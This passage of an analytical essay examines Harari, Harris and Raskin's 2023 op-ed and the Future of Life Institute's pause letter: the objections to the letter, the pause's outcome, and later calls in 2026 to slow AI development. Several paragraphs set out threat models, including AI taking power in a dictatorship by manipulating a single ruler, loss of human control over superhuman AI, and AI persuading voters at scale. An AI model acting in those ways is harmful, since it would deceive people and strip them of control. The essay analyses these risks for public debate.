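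Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, did change that hostility. For a week during the 2024 election campaign, they moved posts expressing partisan animosity or antidemocratic attitudes up or down the X feeds of some of their 1,256 participants. Seeing fewer such posts made people about 2 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale, and seeing more made them about 2.5 degrees colder. The researchers equate each change to roughly three years of the long-term trend in American polarisation.

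Algorithms that only select posts can change political views and feelings, as Harari, Harris and Raskin believed. The measured effects are small and depend on what the algorithm promotes. Nobody has shown that social media feeds unravelled democracy, and experiments on individual users probably couldn't show it.

### Will humans still run the 2028 presidential race?

The op-ed makes one dated forecast, that by 2028 the US presidential race "might no longer be run by humans". Raskin had told the audience at his talk that 2024 would be "the last human election", which implies the same date. The op-ed kept that date but softened the claim with "might".

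Harari's Economist essay refers to an earlier election but makes a weaker claim. It asks readers to imagine AI mass-producing political content, fake news and scriptures for new cults during the 2024 race, a scenario in which humans could still be running every campaign.

In remarks quoted by The Connector, Harris and Raskin described AI that writes messages, tests them on the whole population and builds long relationships with voters in order to persuade them. Elections would then go to whoever had "the greater compute power". If this is what the 2028 forecast means, it could come true with a human still managing the campaign, as long as machines did most of the persuading and decided the result. A stricter reading would also require AI to choose the strategy, including what the candidate promises and where the money goes, with no person regularly overruling it.

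Giansiracusa answered the forecast with "Nope." He wrote that Barack Obama's campaign had used data and algorithms in 2008, and that the tools of 2028 would be fancier but humans would still be in charge.

Early in the 2024 campaign, the Republican National Committee used AI-made images in an advertisement. The Connector mentioned the ad but doubted that it was what Harris and Raskin had in mind. By 2026, according to Hackenburg and colleagues, campaigns were reportedly using AI to hold two-way text conversations with voters. They also concluded that AI could now replace professional persuaders in text-based campaigning, not just assist them. The looser version of the forecast could therefore come true in 2028, at least for text messages. The stricter version still looks unlikely, because a campaign can delegate its writing and canvassing to AI without delegating the choice of the candidate's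 positions.

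## The six-month pause: what the letter asked, the objections and what followed

Harari, Harris and Raskin wanted world leaders to "buy time", but Mollman noted the same day that they offered no specific ideas for regulation or legislation. The pause letter contained many such ideas. All three signed it, so they presumably thought the two requests were compatible, although the op-ed is mainly about deployment and the letter about training.

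### What FLI asked for

The Future of Life Institute asked every AI lab to "immediately pause" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include "all key actors". If the labs couldn't arrange this quickly, it wanted governments to impose a moratorium.

FLI wanted the labs and independent experts to use the pause to write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit and oversee. Systems that followed them should be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Meanwhile, researchers would work to make existing systems safer and easier to understand. Developers would help policymakers set up AI regulators, track powerful systems and large stocks of computing power, label synthetic media, certify systems, make companies liable for harm, fund safety research and prepare institutions for economic and political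 disruption.

The letter doesn't define "more powerful than GPT-4". The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) suggested applying the pause to training runs above some threshold of total computation, but gave no figure. OpenAI had kept GPT-4's figure secret, so other companies could only guess what the limit was. A stated number could have fixed this. The European Union's AI Act of 2024, for example, puts extra duties on general-purpose models whose training takes more than 10²⁵ operations.

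Any fixed number would have become outdated, though. Tegmark told Albergotti that engineers would eventually match GPT-4 with far less hardware, since a human brain does comparably difficult work on about 20 watts. He was more optimistic about verification. Few companies make the specialised chips, sellers could check who their big buyers are, and the largest computing centres use so much power that they are visible from space. But satellite images don't show what a data centre is computing, so inspectors would still need access to the centre.

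| | Op-ed | Pause letter |
|---|---|---|
| Who should act | World leaders and AI companies | All AI labs, or governments if the labs failed to |
| What should slow down | Mainly deployment | Training beyond GPT-4 |
| For how long | No length given | At least six months |
| What happens to GPT-4 | It spreads no faster than cultures can absorb it | It stays in use |
| What the time is for | Upgrading "19th-century institutions" and learning to master AI | Safety protocols and AI governance |

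FLI's pause would not have applied to the systems that worried Harari and his co-authors. FLI confirmed that it did not cover products already on the market, so Microsoft could have kept building GPT-4 into its office software during the pause. The op-ed, by contrast, does not call for limits on private training.

The two remedies would therefore have worked better together, but the training pause would have been slow to take effect. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it seven months later. If the next models had taken about as long to release after training, a training pause beginning in March 2023 would not have changed what the public could use until about October.

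### Present harms and distant ones

The first work FLI cited as evidence of AI's "profound risks" was *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper about the harms of large language models. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who wrote the paper, replied on 31 March 2023 that AI was already doing harm through the people and companies deploying it. They listed the exploitation of workers, the taking of data, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power. They agreed with FLI about watermarking but thought its talk of "powerful digital minds" steered attention towards imaginary dangers.

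Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made a similar complaint in *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks* (2023). They worried less about machines flooding the world with propaganda, as FLI did, than about people relying on chatbots that get things wrong. They also thought containment wouldn't work, because language models are much cheaper to build than nuclear weapons and many people know how. They preferred regulating the products that companies make with AI, through product safety and consumer protection rules. That approach is closer to the op-ed, which compared AI to drugs and aircraft, than to the letter Harari signed.

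The Future of Life Institute replied that present and future harms "are not mutually exclusive challenges". It listed discrimination, misinformation, harm to workers and environmental damage among its concerns, and pointed to its support for the EU's AI Act. The letter also raises near-term concerns, asking whether machines should flood information channels with untruth and automate away all the jobs.

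Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi later tested the distraction claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, published in PNAS in 2025. In three survey experiments with 10,800 participants, they showed people news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits. The headlines about catastrophic risk made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which concerned them much more throughout.

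This is good evidence against the idea that ordinary readers can only worry about a fixed amount. It doesn't settle the critics' complaint, which is also about what legislators put on their agendas and what donors fund. A legislative committee's time is limited in a way that a survey respondent's concern is not.

Critics also accused FLI of hype. To support its statement that AI was becoming "human-competitive at general tasks", FLI cited OpenAI's own report on GPT-4 and a paper by researchers at Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor. Critics could fairly object to these sources, but the claim itself has held up much better than the objection, as the persuasion contests with champion debaters suggest.

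### Too weak, too vague or just a gesture

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI who has warned about AI for two decades, refused to sign because he thought FLI was asking for too little. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (TIME, 2023), he granted that six months would be better than nothing. But he wanted an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies, and he wanted countries to be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. He thought that researchers might need decades to learn how to control a superhuman AI, and that a failed first attempt would kill everyone.

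His premises are much more pessimistic than those of most signatories, but his complaint about the pause's length is hard to answer even on the Future of Life Institute's terms. The institute admitted that its governance proposals would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months" and hoped the pause would create the political will to carry them out. The words "at least" allow for a longer pause, but the letter has no rule for what happens after six months if the protocols aren't ready.

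Bill Gates, whose name pranksters had added to the letter, rejected it because he doubted that "asking one particular group to pause solves the challenges". FLI had partly anticipated this objection by demanding that all key actors take part and that governments step in if necessary, but it had not explained how one government would make another comply.

Sam Altman thought the letter was "missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause". He added that OpenAI was building things on top of GPT-4 that raised safety questions the letter left out. He had an obvious interest in the matter, but his point is good. A company can connect an existing model to the internet, give it tools or let it run other programs without starting a larger training run, and FLI's threshold would not cover any of that.

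FLI answered the general objection that a pause was unworkable by citing the 1975 Asilomar conference, where scientists agreed on rules for combining DNA from different organisms. Biologists had voluntarily stopped some of these experiments about seven months earlier, in July 1974, so their pause was similar in length to the six months the letter requested. But they faced less commercial pressure, since Genentech, one of the first companies to build a business on the technique, was not founded until 1976. Asilomar is encouraging evidence that scientists can agree to stop, but weaker evidence that companies with customers and investors can.

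Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, dismissed the letter as "virtue signalling". He had a stake too, as he had co-founded Inflection, a rival to OpenAI, whose board he had left only that March. The charge fits some signatories better than others. Elon Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, less than four months after signing.

### Would a pause help China?

Harari, Harris and Raskin raised this worry themselves and answered that the West could lose to China because it had released uncontrolled AI into its own society. Their answer relies on their argument about language, since democracies depend on public conversation in a way that dictatorships don't. It is a reasonable defence of slower deployment, but a much weaker one of a pause in training. An unreleased model doesn't corrupt public conversation, and the worry about pausing training is that the West would fall behind in military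 or economic power.

The Future of Life Institute answered the worry about rivals by saying that nobody "wins" by building a system that nobody can control, and that six months is "not long enough for others to 'catch-up.'" The second point is hard to reconcile with the institute's admission about timing. If the work needs much longer than six months, the pause must either end before the work is done or last long enough to revive the worry about rivals.

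Tegmark gave Albergotti an argument that would also apply to a longer pause. He called the problem "overhyped" and said that China had cracked down on its technology companies more than America had, because the Communist Party was terrified that one of them might build a superintelligence and overthrow it. He said each government would first restrain its own companies out of self-interest, and governments would negotiate with one another only after that.

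Harari developed the same thought in a public conversation with Raskin in San Francisco in October 2024, which the Center for Humane Technology published as *Yuval Noah Harari*. He said that no Roman or Chinese emperor ever fell to a democratic revolution, but that over-powerful subordinates killed, toppled or controlled many. To take power in a dictatorship, an AI would only need to manipulate "a single extremely paranoid individual". He concluded that dictators and democracies both have reason to share any discovery about keeping AI under control.

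That is a good argument for sharing safety research but a weaker one for slowing down together, since a dictator who fears his own AI may fear a rival's even more. Harari described the same problem among companies. Most of the people leading the field tell him, after an hour or two of discussion, that they would like to slow down but can't trust their competitors to do the same. He found it odd that these people expect to be able to trust the AI they are building.

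### Signing without expecting a pause

Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, asked early signatories why they had signed the letter. In *Why They're Worried* (2023), they found that many had not believed a six-month pause would happen. Relatively few feared that AI was about to threaten humanity's survival. Many were more troubled by how fast companies were competing to release products, which the op-ed had also criticized.

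Tegmark, the letter's organiser, and Harari have both since suggested that they didn't expect a pause. Tegmark told Albergotti in September 2023 that he "was never expecting there to actually be an immediate pause", although the letter asked for one "immediately". He said his main goal was to make people feel safe discussing whether to slow down, because many feared being called Luddites. When the moderator in San Francisco pointed out that the pause hadn't happened, Harari said "It was a PR trick," according to the Center for Humane Technology.

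Such remarks are convenient after a demand has failed. Struckman and Kupiec's interviews are better evidence because they were published in June 2023, when almost four of the six months remained. However, the two spoke only to people willing to answer. FLI's FAQ had also described a pause by the competing companies as its "central hope", so some people at FLI may have hoped for more than Tegmark later said he expected.

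If Harari is right, the letter was a publicity exercise, and Hoffman's criticism was partly correct. But seeking publicity for a purpose is different from signing to look virtuous, and the letter's success depends on whether it changed the debate.

### What followed

No major lab paused, and by September 2023 companies had sped up their adoption of AI. In April of that year Altman had said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and "won't for some time", so promising a six-month pause might have required little change to its plans, but the company made no such promise. OpenAI released several other models before GPT-5 came out in August 2025, including o1, which it trained to work through problems step by step. On the letter's first anniversary, FLI's Anthony Aguirre wrote that companies had instead made "vast investments" in the infrastructure for training still larger systems.

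The effect on public debate is harder to judge. Tegmark credited the letter with "bringing about this sorely needed conversation" and mentioned hearings in the US Senate and a poll in which two-thirds of Americans wanted some kind of pause. Raskin told the San Francisco audience that people "were not yet talking about the risks of AI" before the letter and that everyone was afterwards. He also said the letter had paved the way for the Center for AI Safety's statement of May 2023, in which several heads of AI companies put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

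Raskin's version can't be quite right, because he gave his own talk on AI risk nearly three weeks before the letter became public and published the op-ed in between. Both men also had a stake in the letter's success. More importantly, ChatGPT had reached a huge audience that winter and GPT-4 had come out two weeks before the letter, so politicians and voters had plenty of other reasons to start asking questions. The poll doesn't separate these causes either.

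The letter's most direct link to later action is small. According to the Future of Life Institute, UNESCO used the letter within days to press governments to act on its 2021 ethical principles for AI, so the letter supported an existing campaign. It probably also made it easier for respectable people to talk about slowing down, but the evidence for this is mostly the order of events and participants' recollections.

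Governments did start building some of the institutions FLI had wanted, but on a much smaller scale than the companies. In the San Francisco conversation, the moderator put the US AI Safety Institute's funding at about $10 million, against $6.5 billion for OpenAI. Harari thought an institute with so little money could not understand what the companies were doing, partly because talented people would go where the best technology was.

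### What Harari has asked for since

After the pause failed to happen, Harari's proposals changed more than his warnings, which grew no milder. Fortune (2023) reported that at the CogX festival in September 2023 he spoke of "the end of human history", meaning the end of the period dominated by human beings.

In San Francisco, Harari explained why he cared so much about time. Industrial technology eventually improved most people's lives, but nobody in 1800 knew how to build an industrial society. Countries experimented with empires and totalitarian regimes on the way, and hundreds of millions of people suffered. He gave humanity a C-minus for how it handled industrialization and feared it would earn the same grade with AI.

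Harari wanted two immediate rules: a ban on AI that poses as human, and legal liability for companies when their algorithms promote harmful material. He also wanted a well-funded international institution to find out what was happening and tell everyone else. He said, roughly, that we need eyes before teeth. He thought other governments could easily verify whether a country had paid its share of the funding, whereas a secret laboratory could defeat a treaty banning autonomous weapons. Secret work could also defeat FLI's pause, though large training runs are harder to hide.

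This departed considerably from his 2023 proposal to ban public releases until the tools were safe. By 2024 he was arguing that nobody can "test history in a laboratory", so a company can't know what a tool will do among millions of people, political parties and armies. If so, testing before release could never have satisfied his earlier condition. Releasing AI gradually, with a capable institution watching, fits his later view better than a ban followed by a launch.

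He also shifted his focus from the deployment of AI towards its development. In October 2025 he signed FLI's *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, AI that greatly outperforms humans at nearly all mental tasks. The ban would last until there was broad scientific consensus that superintelligence could be developed safely and strong public support for doing so. Unlike the pause letter, the statement sets conditions rather than a date for ending the halt. Harari commented that superintelligence would probably "break the very operating system of human civilization", reusing his metaphor from 2023.

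The change follows from his growing emphasis on AI as an agent. In an interview published in July 2026, he said that a knife can't decide whether to murder someone or cut salad, while an AI weapon could choose its target and even invent another weapon (Jiménez Barca, 2026, *Yuval Noah Harari*). His 2023 comparison of AI with a laboratory virus is much less reassuring if AI, unlike a virus, can make plans.

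### The calls to slow down in 2026

By then people inside the AI companies were asking for something similar. On 28 July 2026 more than 1,100 employees signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow down. Altman and Musk quickly agreed, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. In 2023 FLI had guessed that the labs would like a pause but felt unable to stop alone. These statements make that guess more plausible, although public agreement doesn't show that a company would delay a model.

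Harari spoke to The Economist in August, between the two appeals. Musk had told the magazine that AI would far surpass human intelligence within ten years and that people were unlikely to keep control of it. InternetUA's *Харарі оцінив шанси людства зберегти контроль над ШІ* (2026) reported that Harari thought both predictions plausible on current trends. But he rejected the idea that they were inevitable. In ИноСМИ's Russian translation of part of the interview, *ИИ нас победит* (2026), he calls such talk irresponsible and mocks the richest man in the world for claiming he can do nothing.

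cnyes' summary of the interview, *尤瓦爾· 赫拉利:我們正在主動把鑰匙交給AI*, adds that he urged American voters to ask politicians before the midterm elections whether they would slow the race, and that he called for an immediate ban on legal personhood for AI. The summary is second-hand, but the personhood ban was already a theme when he and Tegmark appeared together at Davos that January.

Harari doesn't appear to have answered Amodei directly. Three weeks after Amodei's appeal, Harari shared a stage in London with the journalist Maria Ressa, who asked whether AI development should be stopped or paused. According to The Nerve's *Yuval Noah Harari on the threat of AI* (2026), he replied, "This is obviously not what we advocate," explaining that AI could do a lot of good in medicine, transport and schools. He added, "But don't race to superintelligence."

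The first half of that answer is less of a retreat from the pause letter, which Harari had signed, than it sounds. FLI had also written that it was not asking for a general pause on AI development, and had suggested that society enjoy a long "AI summer" with the systems it already had. Harari's advice in London to put existing AI to good use is much the same idea. He gave no length of time and did not say how anyone would recognise the point at which a stronger model becomes part of the race.
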